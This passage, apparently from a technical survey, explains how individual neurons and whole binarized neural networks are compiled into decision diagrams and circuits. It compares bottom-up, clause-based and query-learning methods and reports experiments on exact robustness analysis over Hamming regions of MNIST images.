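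The number of nodes depends on how many values the sum can take. Before the test of input i, the sum lies between the total of the negative weights on the inputs already set and the total of the positive ones. That range contains 1 + |w₁| + … + |wᵢ₋₁| integers. Since |wᵢ| is at least 1, this is at most |w₁| + … + |wₙ|, which is at most W. With n inputs, there are at most nW nodes, and each takes constant time to create.

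For the example neuron in the form A + B − C ≥ 1, W is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the bound is 3 × 4 = 12. The possible sums are 0 before A, 0 or 1 before B, and 0, 1 or 2 before C, so the construction creates six nodes. A sum of 0 before C can never reach the threshold, and a sum of 2 can't fall below it. Removing these two nodes leaves four:

| Node | If the input is off | If the input is on |
|---|---|---|
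| A | go to B₀ | go to B₁ |
| B₀ (A is off) | do not fire | go to C |
| B₁ (A is on) | go to C | fire |
| C | fire | do not fire |

W depends on the weights used to represent a function, but the smallest diagram depends only on the function itself. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) compares 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5 with 30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007. Both rule out exactly the inputs where x₃ is on together with x₁ or x₂, so they have the same diagram of three decision nodes, but the bound nW is 42 for the first and 420,015 for the second.

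Abío and colleagues' algorithm combines integer weights with intervals like those of Chan and Darwiche, and stops as soon as the remaining weights can no longer change the answer. It directly builds the smallest diagram for a given variable order in O(nm log m) time, where m is the size of that diagram. Large weights slow it down only if they make the diagram large.

### How many digits to keep

Trained weights are rarely integers, so one must first scale and truncate them. With one decimal digit, the example neuron becomes 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, with a bound of 105 nodes. With two digits, it becomes 115A + 95B − 105C ≥ 52, with a bound of 1,101. Both conditions have the original truth table and compile to the same four-node diagram. Truncating all the decimals gives A − C ≥ 0, which is wrong on two of the eight inputs.

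Each extra digit makes W about ten times larger, so for d digits the bound grows as 10^d. The method is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the values of the weights but exponential in the number of digits needed to write them. For a fixed number of digits, the time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. If a neuron has 256 inputs and its weights and threshold lie between −1 and 1, two digits give a W of at most 25,700 and a bound of about 6.6 million nodes. A computer's memory can easily hold that many nodes, but not 2^128. Five digits raise the bound to 6.6 billion, and Shi and colleagues ran out of memory at that precision. Compiling a neuron exactly is NP-hard, so a method that stays fast for any number of inputs and digits is unlikely to exist.

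### Weights of +1 and −1: counting literals

A neuron in a BNN fires when at least k of its n literals are true, so the only thing to remember is how many have been true so far. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, a tool for analysing BNNs with decision diagrams, arrange the nodes in a grid. Each row corresponds to a number of true literals so far, and each column to a number of false ones. For the example neuron, which needs two of "A", "B" and "not C", the grid is

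| | None false yet | One false |
|---|---|---|
| None true yet | test A | test B |
| One true | test B | test C |

A true literal moves the path down and a false one moves it right. The last literal is "not C", so the path moves down there when C is off. If the path leaves the grid at the bottom, two literals are true and the neuron fires. If it leaves at the right, two are false and the neuron can't fire. The grid has the same four nodes as before.

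In general, the grid has k rows and n − k + 1 columns, because the output is settled once k literals are true or n − k + 1 are false. This gives k(n − k + 1) nodes, which is O((n − k)k) when k is between 1 and n − 1, and building the grid takes time proportional to its size. No two nodes represent the same remaining condition, so the grid is the smallest OBDD, and by symmetry its size is the same for every variable order. The grid is largest when k is about half of n, so a neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image needs at most 154,056 nodes. The guarantee of Tang and colleagues is much weaker here because the margin of such a neuron is at best 1/n, which makes their bound of order n⁶ log n.

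Unequal weights can also produce a cardinality constraint, as the example neuron's original weights do. Earlier work had used a family of constraints with large, unequal weights to show exponential growth in diagram size. Abío and colleagues found that each constraint in this family is equivalent to a cardinality constraint and has a diagram of quadratic size. The earlier construction had failed to merge equivalent remainders.

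### Folding in batch normalisation

BNN neurons usually include a batch normalisation step between the weighted sum and the activation. During training, this step keeps the sums in a convenient range. Afterwards its parameters are constants: a mean μ, a standard deviation σ > 0, a scale α and a shift γ. If y is the weighted sum plus the bias b, the neuron computes

z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ

and outputs +1 when z ≥ 0. Because z rises or falls steadily with y, the whole step amounts to comparing the weighted sum with a fixed number. *FINN* (2016), a framework for running BNNs on reconfigurable chips, uses this to save hardware. *A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2026) notes that the replacement is exact, and that it also works in a first layer with real-valued inputs. In that case, though, the result is no longer a count of literals.

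To find k, suppose first that α is positive. Then z ≥ 0 means that the weighted sum without the bias is at least

θ = μ − b − γσ/α.

BNNs use inputs of +1 and −1, so each true literal adds 1 to the sum and each false one subtracts 1. With L true literals the sum is L − (n − L) = 2L − n. The neuron therefore fires when L ≥ (n + θ)/2, and since L is a whole number,

k = (n + θ)/2, rounded up.

This rounding changes no outputs, unlike the rounding of real weights.

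If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the neuron fires when L ≤ (n + θ)/2. Negating every literal, as if all the weights had changed sign, turns this upper limit into a lower one, so at least (n − θ)/2 of the new literals, again rounded up, must be true. If α is 0, the output is constant and determined by the sign of γ.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with weights +1 and −1, b = −0.5, μ = −0.1, σ = 2, α = 0.12 and γ = 0.1. Here θ is about −1.27 and (2 − 1.27)/2 is about 0.37, which rounds up to k = 1, so the neuron fires when x₁ is on or x₂ is off. Changing the signs of both α and γ leaves θ the same but reverses the inequality. The threshold is then (2 + 1.27)/2, which rounds up to 2, so the neuron fires only when x₁ is off and x₂ is on. This is the negation of the original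 function.

Zhang and colleagues map z = 0 to +1, whereas *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), which uses the same kind of constraint to study the computational complexity of explaining BNNs, maps it to −1. When z = 0 maps to −1 and α is positive, L must be strictly greater than (n + θ)/2, so k is one higher whenever that number is whole. If the compiler and the deployed network use different conventions, the compiled diagram can represent a slightly different function.

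### Output layers with several classes

A network that chooses among several classes usually ends in an argmax layer, which computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Because the output is no longer a single bit, Zhang and colleagues build a separate diagram for each class. The diagram for class j is true when class j scores higher than every other class, and each of these comparisons is a threshold function.

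To compare classes j and i in a BNN, subtract their weights. Inputs with the same weight in both cancel out. On each of the other m inputs the difference is +2 or −2, which gives a literal as before. With L of these m literals true, the weighted sums differ by 2(2L − m), so class j scores at least as high as class i when

L ≥ m/2 + (bᵢ − bⱼ)/4,

where bᵢ and bⱼ are the biases. Rounding up gives k, and the grid construction applies. Ties need a rule here too. If the first of the tied classes wins, class j must strictly beat every class listed before it, so k goes up by one for those classes when the right-hand side is a whole number.

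In another example from Narodytska and colleagues, class 1 has weights +1 and −1 and bias −0.5, while class 2 has weights −1 and +1 and bias 0.2. Both inputs affect the comparison, so m = 2 and the right-hand side is 1 + 0.7/4 = 1.175. Class 1 therefore wins only when both literals are true, which means x₁ is on and x₂ is off.

With real weights, each comparison is still a threshold function whose weights are the differences between the two classes' weights. One can compile it by merging intervals or, after rounding, by using partial sums. Chan and Darwiche also outlined a way to build one diagram with an end point for each class. Each node would store a region, instead of an interval, with one dimension fewer than the number of classes.

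With ten classes, each class is compared with nine others, so the separate diagrams require 90 cardinality constraints. Each constraint has a small diagram, but a class wins only if all nine of its constraints hold, so the compiler must conjoin nine diagrams, and their sizes can multiply.

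## Compiling a whole network over all its inputs

A neuron's compiled circuit represents its output as a function of its own inputs, which are the network's inputs in the first layer but the outputs of other neurons in later layers. Feeding the first layer's circuits into the second layer's, and so on, produces a circuit for the whole network. This circuit gives the right output on every input, and its size is the sum of the sizes of its parts. But neurons in the same layer usually share some inputs, so the joined circuit is no longer decomposable, and the quick methods for finding and counting satisfying inputs give wrong answers.

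### Two neurons that share inputs

A small network might have four inputs, A, B, C and D, and two hidden neurons. The first hidden neuron is the example neuron, which fires when at least two of "A", "B" and "not C" are true. The second fires when at least two of "B", "C" and "D" are true. The output neuron fires when both hidden neurons do, so a single and-gate can join their circuits, both of which depend on B and C.

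With B off, the first neuron fires only when A is on and C is off, and the second only when C and D are both on. The network therefore can't fire with B off, because C would have to be on and off at once. The linear-time test wrongly reports that it can, because each neuron can fire separately. Counting also gives a wrong result. With B on, each hidden neuron fires on three of the four settings of its other two inputs. The and-gate rule multiplies three by three to get nine, but A, C and D have only eight settings between them, and the network fires on four of those.

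A tractable circuit must account for how the two neurons interact. For two OBDDs with the same variable order, the computer follows both diagrams at once and creates a node for each pair of positions that some partial input reaches. With the order A, B, C, D, two four-node diagrams produce seven pairs. The pair reached when A is on and B is off leads to "do not fire" whatever C is, and removing it leaves six nodes.

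| Node | If the input is off | If the input is on |
|---|---|---|
| A | go to B₀ | go to B₁ |
| B₀ (A is off) | do not fire | go to C₀ |
| B₁ (A is on) | do not fire | go to C₁ |
| C₀ | go to D | do not fire |
| C₁ | go to D | fire |
| D | do not fire | fire |

Each neuron's diagram has four nodes under every variable order, but the size of the combined diagram depends on the order. The table shows that the network fires when B is on and either A and C are both on, or C is off and D is on. If the order starts with B and then C, the combined diagram needs only four nodes.

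The number of pairs is at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes, and each additional neuron multiplies this limit by the size of its own diagram. A BNN neuron with 13 inputs has a diagram of at most 49 nodes, so for 13 such neurons the limit is 49^13, or about 10^22. This is far higher than necessary for so few inputs. Every function of 13 inputs has an OBDD with at most 1,299 nodes, even if each path tests all the inputs, because there are only 256 functions of the last three inputs, 16 of the last two and 4 of the last one. With 256 inputs, the corresponding limit is too high to rule out an unmanageably large diagram.

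Building the diagram for a BNN in one go gives a more useful limit on its size. The nodes only need to distinguish how many literals have been true so far for each first-layer neuron, because the output depends only on these counts and the inputs not yet read. With n inputs and m first-layer neurons, there are at most (n + 1)^m combinations of counts at each depth. For 64 inputs and five neurons, this allows up to about 7 × 10^10 nodes in total, and each further neuron can multiply the limit by 65. The limit therefore depends more on the width of the first layer than on the number of inputs.

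### Bottom-up compilation with SDDs

Bottom-up compilation makes a tractable circuit for each neuron in turn, from the first layer to the output. Choi and colleagues combined SDDs this way in 2019, and Shi and colleagues did the same with their faster neuron compiler. Zhang and colleagues also built diagrams for BNNs, but one block of layers at a time.

Suppose a second-layer neuron's OBDD has a node that tests the hidden neuron h, and continues to X if h fires and to Y if it doesn't. In logical form, the node is

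(h and X) or (not h and Y).

When the compiler reaches this node, it already has SDDs for h, X and Y in terms of the network's inputs. It combines them with one negation, two conjunctions and one disjunction. A second-layer BNN neuron that takes input from 13 others can have 49 such nodes, so compiling it can take nearly 150 conjunctions and disjunctions, each of which may enlarge the SDD.

Shi and colleagues used this method on a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s in 16 by 16 black-and-white images with 98.74% accuracy. The network has two convolution layers, in which each neuron reads only a small window of the layer below. Its SDD has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. They also compiled two networks that distinguish 1s from 2s. Both are accurate, but they differ sharply in robustness, and their SDDs have 1,298 and 203 nodes. All three SDDs cover all 2^256 possible images. The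 sixfold difference between the two networks for the same task suggests that an SDD's size depends heavily on what the network learned, which is hard to predict before compiling it.

Convolution probably explains much of this success. Shih, whose thesis follows Choi and colleagues' set-up, describes a network for 16 by 16 images in which 49 first-layer neurons each read a 3 by 3 window. If a diagram tests the pixels row by row, at most eight of these windows are partly read at a time. Once a window has been fully read, only its neuron's single output bit still matters. In a fully connected layer, every neuron's count is incomplete until the last pixel is read. Shih found the fully connected network harder to compile and had to shrink its images to 8 by 8 pixels.

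The size of a single step is also less predictable than the polynomial bound for SDDs suggests, because the bound fails if the compiler returns the unique standard form, called a reduced SDD. Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2014) proved this in *On the Role of Canonicity in Bottom-up Knowledge Compilation* with a function that finds the first of Y₁, …, Yₙ that is on and returns the X with the same number. If a decision has the Xs on its left and the Ys on its right, a reduced SDD needs 2^n cases, because every setting of the Xs leaves a different condition on the Ys. An unreduced SDD may keep several cases with the same sub, so it can first list the 2n + 1 possible outcomes separately. They did this using a vtree with one extra, irrelevant variable, and the size then grows only as n². Even fixing a single variable can make a reduced SDD exponentially larger.

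Van den Broeck and Darwiche nevertheless found that reduced SDDs are the better choice for compilation. Without reduction, their compiler failed on ten of 30 benchmark logic circuits, often because it ran out of its 4 GB of memory. One of the other circuits took 17,265,164 elements unreduced and 5,805 reduced. Reduction helps because each function then has only one SDD for a given vtree, so the compiler can detect that it has already combined two functions and reuse the result. Without reduction, a function can have many SDDs, and the compiler repeats the work for each. Searching for a better vtree during compilation cut the 5,805-element SDD to 1,603 elements, and cut another circuit's SDD from 668,531 to 3,056.

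Even with a good vtree, a compiler can run out of memory when the final circuit would be small. De Colnet and Mengel (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Intermediate Results in Bottom-Up Knowledge Compilation*, proved that this is sometimes unavoidable. Their formulas describe a graph in which each edge is a variable and each vertex requires either an odd or an even number of its edges to be on. A triangle where every vertex requires an odd number has no solution, because each edge counts at two vertices, which makes the total even, but three odd numbers have an odd sum. Its formula therefore compiles to the constant 0. For larger graphs with many connections, however, a compiler that joins the clauses one by one must at some point build a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of variables, whatever order it joins them in and even if it changes the vtree along the way.

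A SAT solver could detect in advance that such a formula has no solution, but the problem also arises for satisfiable formulas. De Colnet and Mengel add a new variable x to every clause, which makes the whole formula equivalent to x. The final circuit then has a single node, but the intermediate circuits are still exponentially large.

The theorem covers compilers that only conjoin clauses, on formulas chosen to be hard, so it doesn't prove that trained networks cause the same growth. But the bottom-up method does nothing to prevent it. In Bertossi and León's three-neuron network, the mixed neuron has no effect on the output, yet a bottom-up compiler would build that neuron's circuit before detecting this. In a large network, a hidden neuron whose circuit doesn't fit in memory can stop the compilation even if the output's circuit would be simple.

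### Compiling through clauses

Bertossi and León turn the whole BNN into a CNF formula. They then compile the formula into an SDD with the PySDD package and convert the SDD into a d-DNNF. They chose this path partly because software for several of the steps already existed.

Bertossi and León build on an encoding by Narodytska and colleagues that introduces auxiliary variables for intermediate results. A SAT solver can handle these variables, but a Shap computation would treat them as extra input features, and forgetting them after compilation could destroy the circuit's determinism. Bertossi and León therefore write every neuron directly in terms of the network's inputs, without auxiliary variables.

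For each neuron they fill in a grid of formulas. The entry in row k and column t is true when at least t of the first k literals are true. This happens if at least t of the earlier literals are true, or if literal k is true along with at least t − 1 of the earlier ones. For the mixed neuron, which fires when at least two of "not x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" are true, the grid is

| Literals so far | At least one true | At least two true |
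|---|---|---|
| not x₁ | not x₁ | never |
| and not x₂ | not x₁ or not x₂ | not x₁ and not x₂ |
| and x₃ | not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ | [x₃ and (not x₁ or not x₂)] or (not x₁ and not x₂) |

The bottom right entry is the neuron's formula. In the next layer, the same construction uses these formulas in place of single literals. In a formula, a hidden neuron's formula must be written out again wherever that neuron is used, whereas a circuit can reuse the same gate. The output formula of the three-neuron network uses hidden neurons five times, and each hidden neuron's formula has five literals, so the full formula has 25. Bertossi and León simplify the formulas with a SAT solver during construction, and here the result is only three clauses with two literals each, which together require that no two inputs are on at once.

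Simplification can't always keep the CNF small, because even a single neuron can need a huge one. The constraint "at least k of n" requires a clause for every choice of n − k + 1 literals, since any set of that size must contain a true one. For k = 7 and n = 13, this is 1,716 clauses. For k = 32 and n = 64, it is about 1.8 × 10^18, while the OBDD for the same neuron has 1,056 nodes. Most encodings use auxiliary variables to avoid this growth.

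The 13-input network in the housing experiment became a CNF formula with 2,391 clauses. Producing this formula took almost all of the 1.3-hour compilation, although in theory the SDD step is the slow one because its running time is exponential in the treewidth. The formula's treewidth was 12, the maximum for 13 variables, so only the small number of inputs kept the theoretical running time low.

The final circuit has 18,671 nodes, counted after the conversion limited every gate to two inputs and made the circuit smooth. The function requires far fewer. An OBDD that tests every input on each path is already smooth, and each of its nodes converts to three gates. Such an OBDD needs at most 1,299 nodes for any function of 13 inputs, so a suitable circuit with fewer than 4,000 gates must exist. Most of the 18,671 nodes therefore come from the way the network was compiled rather than from the network.

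Users who only need counts can keep the auxiliary variables and give the CNF to a top-down compiler such as d4, which records the steps of an exhaustive search over assignments. De Colnet and Mengel note that this avoids the oversized intermediate circuits of bottom-up compilation. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), d4 can compile formulas that no SDD compiler can handle, such as the rules of 6 by 6 Sudoku, but it cannot compile the rules of 9 by 9 Sudoku. However, the resulting circuits are hard to combine with others.

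### Learning the diagram from queries

Shih, Darwiche and Choi developed a third method, which starts with a guessed diagram and corrects it until it agrees with the network, instead of translating the network's structure. The idea goes back to Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time. An OBDD that tests every variable is a finite automaton whose string is the input bits.

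The learner uses two kinds of query. A membership query asks for the network's output on one input, and running the network answers it. An equivalence query asks whether the current diagram agrees with the network on every input and, if not, requests a counterexample. Shih answers it with a SAT solver. The formula contains an encoding of the network with output O, an encoding of the diagram with output R (five clauses for each node), and the two clauses

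(O or R) and (not O or not R),

which require the outputs to differ. A solution to the formula is a counterexample, and if there is none, the diagram is exact.

In one possible round on the four-input network above, the variable order is B, A, C, D, and the current diagram fires when B is on and at least one of C and D is on. The diagram does not depend on A, so "B on, A on" and "B on, A off" lead to the same C node. The learner stores "B on, A on" as that node's representative.

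1. The solver returns the counterexample B = 1, A = 0, C = 1, D = 0, where the diagram fires but the network doesn't.
2. The learner replaces the start of the counterexample with the node's representative and queries the network on B = 1, A = 1, C = 1, D = 0. This time the network fires. The two partial inputs need separate nodes, because the same completion leads to different outputs.
3. The learner creates a second C node for "B on, A off" and tries its four completions. The network fires only with C off and D on, so the new node leads to the existing D node when C is off and to "do not fire" when C is on.
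4. The solver finds no further counterexample, and the learner stops with an exact diagram of five nodes.

In larger networks, a new node usually corrects only part of the error, and many more rounds follow. Shih uses the algorithm from *An Efficient Exact Learning Algorithm for Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Nakamura, 1997). Nakamura proved that it learns a diagram with n nodes and m variables using at most n equivalence queries and 2n(⌈log₂ m⌉ + 3n) membership queries. For 5,000 nodes and 256 pixels, that allows up to 5,000 solver calls and about 150 million runs of the network. *Query Learning Algorithm for Ordered Multi-Terminal Binary Decision Diagrams* (Nakamura, 2024) extends the method to diagrams with more than two end points, which would suit networks with several classes, and reduces the 3n in the membership bound to 2n.

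Counting equivalence queries leaves out most of the computation, since each query is a new SAT problem. The learner can finish only if the solver proves, in the last query, that the diagram and the network agree on every input. In Shih's experiments, the SAT queries were the main bottleneck. Membership queries became a second bottleneck as the diagrams grew, because their number is quadratic in the number of nodes.

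Shih trained networks to tell 0s from 8s and allowed one hour on a single processor for each compilation. The fully connected BNN had 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and an accuracy of 94%. Its CNF had 41,553 clauses, which preprocessing reduced to 23,254. The convolutional network with 256 inputs reached 97% accuracy. It used sigmoid activations, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1, during training and step activations afterwards. It had four times as many inputs as the BNN, but its CNF had only 11,638 clauses after preprocessing. For both networks, Shih reports diagrams only for regions around single images. The method compiled only one network over all its inputs, a convolutional one for 8 by 8 images, which has 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, possible inputs.

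### Comparing the methods

| | Bottom-up | Through clauses | By learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs from the network | a circuit for each neuron | +1 and −1 weights | a way to run it and a CNF encoding |
| Largest network compiled over all inputs | 256 pixels, two convolution layers | 13 inputs, 13 hidden neurons | 64 pixels, convolutional |
| What runs out first | memory, on an intermediate circuit | time, on expanding the clauses | time, on solver calls |
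| What an unfinished run leaves | exact circuits for the finished neurons | exact formulas for the finished neurons | a diagram that may be wrong anywhere |

The experiments used different tasks, hardware and time limits, so the sizes are not directly comparable. Still, the closest comparison favours bottom-up compilation, which handled all images for a 16 by 16 convolutional network, while learning did so only at 8 by 8. Bottom-up compilation also works with real weights, since it needs only a circuit for each neuron. Expanding a network into clauses without auxiliary variables has few advantages beyond about a dozen inputs, unless each neuron has very few inputs.

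Learning has an advantage when the network's function is much simpler than its parts. The hypothesis diagram never has more nodes than the finished one, so the method avoids the large intermediate circuits of bottom-up compilation. It is worth trying when a network seems to have learned a simple rule but the circuits for its hidden neurons don't fit in memory. The solver may still fail on the network's clauses, and the finished OBDD may be larger than an SDD for the same function.

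The methods also differ in how useful their partial results are when compilation doesn't finish. Circuits for the finished neurons are exact, but they can't answer questions about the network's output. For formulas in general, *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* describes a variant of d-DNNF compilation that lists as many satisfying inputs as a budget allows, then derives one circuit that bounds the function from below and another that bounds it from above. An unfinished learning run provides no such bounds. Shih addresses this by compiling a small region of inputs first and enlarging it step by step, using each finished diagram as the starting guess for the next region. If time runs out, the last finished diagram is still exact on its region.

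## Compiling only a region of inputs

A network is easier to compile over a region than over all inputs because most combinations of hidden values never occur in the region, and the compiler can skip them. Zhang and colleagues built BDD4BNN around this idea in 2021. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, BNNQuanalyst, which adds parallel processing. Both tools compile binarized neural networks into binary decision diagrams that are exact on every input in the region.

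### Describing the region

The tools accept two kinds of region. One is the Hamming region, which contains every input within r bit flips of a chosen input. At least n − r of the n bits must match the chosen input, which is a cardinality constraint. For example, if the chosen input is 11100 and r = 2, at least three of "x₁", "x₂", "x₃", "not x₄" and "not x₅" must be true. The grid construction for BNN neurons handles cardinality constraints, so it also works for Hamming regions, where it produces (n − r)(r + 1) nodes.

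The other kind of region fixes some bits at their values in the chosen input and lets the rest vary. Letting the last two bits of 1000 vary gives the four inputs that satisfy "x₁ and not x₂". The region's diagram is a chain with one node for each fixed bit.

Either diagram is small, however many inputs the region contains. For a 784-pixel image, the region within 40 pixel flips contains more than 10^67 images, but its diagram has only 30,504 nodes. The hard part is representing the network's behavior within the region.

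### Passing the region through the network

BDD4BNN treats each hidden layer, including its batch normalisation and step activation, as one block. It compiles the blocks in order:

1. It builds a diagram for each neuron's cardinality constraint and adds a variable that is true exactly when the neuron fires. Conjoining these diagrams with the region's diagram links each input in the region to the hidden values it produces.
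2. It forgets the input variables, which leaves the set of hidden values that can occur.
3. It compiles the next block on that set only, and repeats these steps up to the last hidden layer.
4. It joins the blocks and forgets the variables between them, so that the network's inputs are linked directly to the last hidden layer.
5. For each class, it adds the constraints under which that class wins. This gives one diagram per class.

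The four-input network from the previous section shows why compiling only a region helps. Its first hidden neuron outputs 1 when at least two of "A", "B" and "not C" are true, its second when at least two of "B", "C" and "D" are true, and the network outputs 1 when both neurons do. Of the 16 possible inputs, five differ from A = B = C = D = 1 in at most one variable.

| A, B, C, D | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
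|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Within the region, the second hidden neuron always fires, so only two of the four combinations of hidden outputs occur. The output therefore depends only on the first neuron, and the network fires exactly when A and B are both on. This rule fails two flips away, at A = B = 1 and C = D = 0. BDD4BNN prevents such mistakes by making every class's diagram false outside the region. If all the diagrams are false for an input, the compilation doesn't cover it.

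The savings are much larger in bigger networks. A 100-pixel image has 5,051 images within two flips, so a layer of 50 neurons can produce at most 5,051 of its 2^50 combinations in that region. Zhang and colleagues compiled such a region in 0.42 seconds for a network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons. When they did not pass the possible values forward, the same compilation did not finish in eight hours. Passing values forward can add work when compiling the whole input space, because nearly every hidden combination may occur.

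Forgetting many variables can make an OBDD exponentially larger, so the method isn't guaranteed to be fast in general. In practice, it was much faster than the alternatives. For the same network and distance, a CNF encoding had 337,646 variables and 601,556 clauses, and compiling it into a diagram took more than eight hours, compared with 0.33 seconds for the direct method. The direct method also combines the neurons' diagrams in halves instead of adding them one at a time, which made compilation two to four times faster.

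Zhang and colleagues also tested the network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons that Shih, Darwiche and Choi had compiled by learning. For the images that differ from a drawing of a smiling face in at most five pixels, learning took 25,645 seconds and BNNQuanalyst took 0.09 seconds. The learned diagram was slightly smaller, with 12,297 nodes compared with 13,127 for BNNQuanalyst's, perhaps because its output outside the region doesn't have to match the network's.

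### All inputs compared with a region

Zhang and colleagues tested BDD4BNN on 12 BNNs trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They shrank most of the images and made every pixel black or white. The networks' accuracies ranged from 12% on 3 by 3 images to 88% on full 28 by 28 images, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten digits. Each compilation ran on one processor core, with limits of 128 GB of memory and eight hours.

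Four of the five smallest networks compiled over all inputs, and the fifth, with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons, ran out of time. A network with 36 inputs took 10,925 seconds to compile, and its circuit had 152,830,875 nodes. The four compiled networks had accuracies between 12% and 29%, so none was a useful classifier.

They then compiled the eight larger networks on regions around ten images, one of each digit. The table gives average times in seconds. Where fewer than ten images finished, the number that did is in brackets. Layer sizes are listed in order from the input pixels to the ten classes.

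| Layer sizes | Accuracy | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 | Distance 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 10, 10 | 49% | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| 100, 50, 10 | 73% | 4.2 | 109 | 2,293 | 17,811 (5) |
| 100, 100, 10 | 75% | 22.7 | 653 | 17,399 (9) | none |
| 100, 50, 20, 10 | 71% | 2.0 | 44.5 | 1,147 | 12,491 (9) |
| 100, 100, 50, 10 | 77% | 63.3 | 1,429 | 17,039 (6) | none |
| 100, 50, 30, 30, 10 | 81% | 4.9 | 101 | 1,910 | 20,484 (5) |
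| 784, 30, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 88% | 5.7 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 238 |
| 784, 50, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 87% | 12.9 | 16.9 | 403 | 11,058 (9) |

All 80 cases finished compiling at distances up to 4, but only 75 finished at distance 5 and 48 at distance 6. The number of neurons per layer affected compilation time more than the number of layers. At distance 4, increasing a single hidden layer from 50 to 100 neurons made compilation six times slower, while adding a second layer of 20 neurons after the original layer of 50 made it faster.

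For the 100-pixel networks, compilation time grew about as fast as the number of images in the region. Going from three flips to four multiplies the number of images by 24.5, and compilation times rose by a factor of 21 to 29. This suggests that compilation did little better than checking the images one by one. Compiling the network with one layer of 100 neurons took 653 seconds for 4,087,976 images, or about 6,300 images a second. Running a network this small on every image could easily be faster and would give the same counts.

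The 784-pixel networks are a much better case for compilation. Compiling the 88% network took 6.6 seconds for a region of about 15.7 billion images, or 2.4 billion images a second. The whole input space of the 36-input network has a little over four times as many images, but took over 1,600 times as long to compile.

A likely reason is that a few flips have less effect on a neuron with many inputs. With inputs and weights of +1 and −1, each flip changes a neuron's sum by 2, so four flips change it by at most 8. If the signs were random, the sum would typically have a magnitude of about 28 for 784 inputs but only 10 for 100, so more of the neurons with 784 inputs should be too far from their thresholds for four flips to change their outputs.

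If the network gives the same answer for every input in the region, the diagram for that class is the region's own diagram. For an image of a 0, the 87% network's diagrams had 2,347, 3,125 and 3,901 nodes at distances 2, 3 and 4, which in each case is the size of the region's diagram plus one end point.

### Wider networks and more processors

BNNQuanalyst can use many processor threads, or workers. By switching to a different decision-diagram package and using 39 workers, Zhang and colleagues cut the time for the 36-input network from 10,947 seconds to 111. The new package made the analysis about five times faster, and the extra workers made it another 22 times faster. The analysis of the 64-input network still timed out.

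The experiments tested regions on 12 networks with ten images each, for a total of 120 cases at each distance. The new networks included two with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. One took 400 pixels as input and was 83% accurate, and the other took 784 and was 85% accurate. Four others classified clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, with accuracies of only 39% to 50%. All runs had up to 256 GB of memory.

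| Distance | Finished with the original package | Finished with 39 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 108 | 119 |
| 5 | 69 | 95 |

With more processors, the runs that failed usually ran out of memory rather than time. At distance 5, 41 of the 51 failed runs with the original package ran out of time, while 21 of the 25 failed runs with 39 workers ran out of memory. On small regions, coordinating the workers could take longer than the compilation.

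Results on the new networks also confirmed the effect of width. At distance 4 with the original package, the 784-pixel network with one layer of 100 neurons timed out on six of ten images. The one with four layers of 50 finished all ten, in an average of 74 seconds each.

The task seemed to matter less. With one worker, a network with layer sizes 100, 100, 50 and 10 took an average of 671 seconds at distance 4 on digits and 686 on clothing. With layer sizes 100, 50, 20 and 10, the times were 61 seconds on digits and 108 on clothing.

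### What a region covers

The number of images within four flips of a 784-pixel image is

1 + 784 + 306,936 + 80,007,984 + 15,621,558,876 = 15,701,874,581.

The terms count the images with zero, one, two, three and four flipped pixels. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, black-and-white images of this size, so the region contains a fraction of about 1.5 × 10^−226 of them.

Almost all of those images are speckle, so it is more useful to know which realistic changes the region includes. It includes any four faulty pixels, but not a small shift of the digit. Moving a 20-pixel-tall vertical stroke sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels off and 20 on, for a distance of 40.

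A proof on the region means that no combination of up to four flips changes the network's output. The proof succeeded for the 88% network on eight of the ten images. The network misclassified the image of a 5 before any flips, and it classified 2,762,267,796 of the images around the 1, or 17.6%, as a 2.

The proof doesn't apply to images five flips away or to other images of the same digit. It covers changes to the original greyscale picture only if they flip at most four pixels after conversion to black and white. A slight change in brightness could flip more than that along the edges of a stroke.

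Compiling a region around each image in a test set would extend the coverage. At an average of 6.6 seconds per region, the 10,000 MNIST test images would take about 18 hours on one core. The results would give the exact share of test images on which the network is both correct and safe against four flips, but that share would be only a statistical estimate of how the network performs on new images.

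### Finding the largest safe distance

Both tools search for the maximal safe Hamming distance, which is the largest number of flips an image can tolerate. The search starts at a distance r and allows a share ε of the inputs to be bad. Setting ε to 0 allows no bad inputs.

If the share of bad inputs at distance r is above ε, the search moves inwards. It conjoins the existing class diagrams with the diagram for distance r − 1 and counts again, without recompiling the network. Otherwise, the search moves outwards, compiles only the inputs at distance exactly r + 1, and adds them to the existing diagrams with "or".

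Reusing a compiled region saves far more work when the next region is smaller than when it is larger. For a 784-pixel image, over 99% of the images within distance 5 are at distance exactly 5, so the region compiled for distance 4 covers very little of the region for distance 5.

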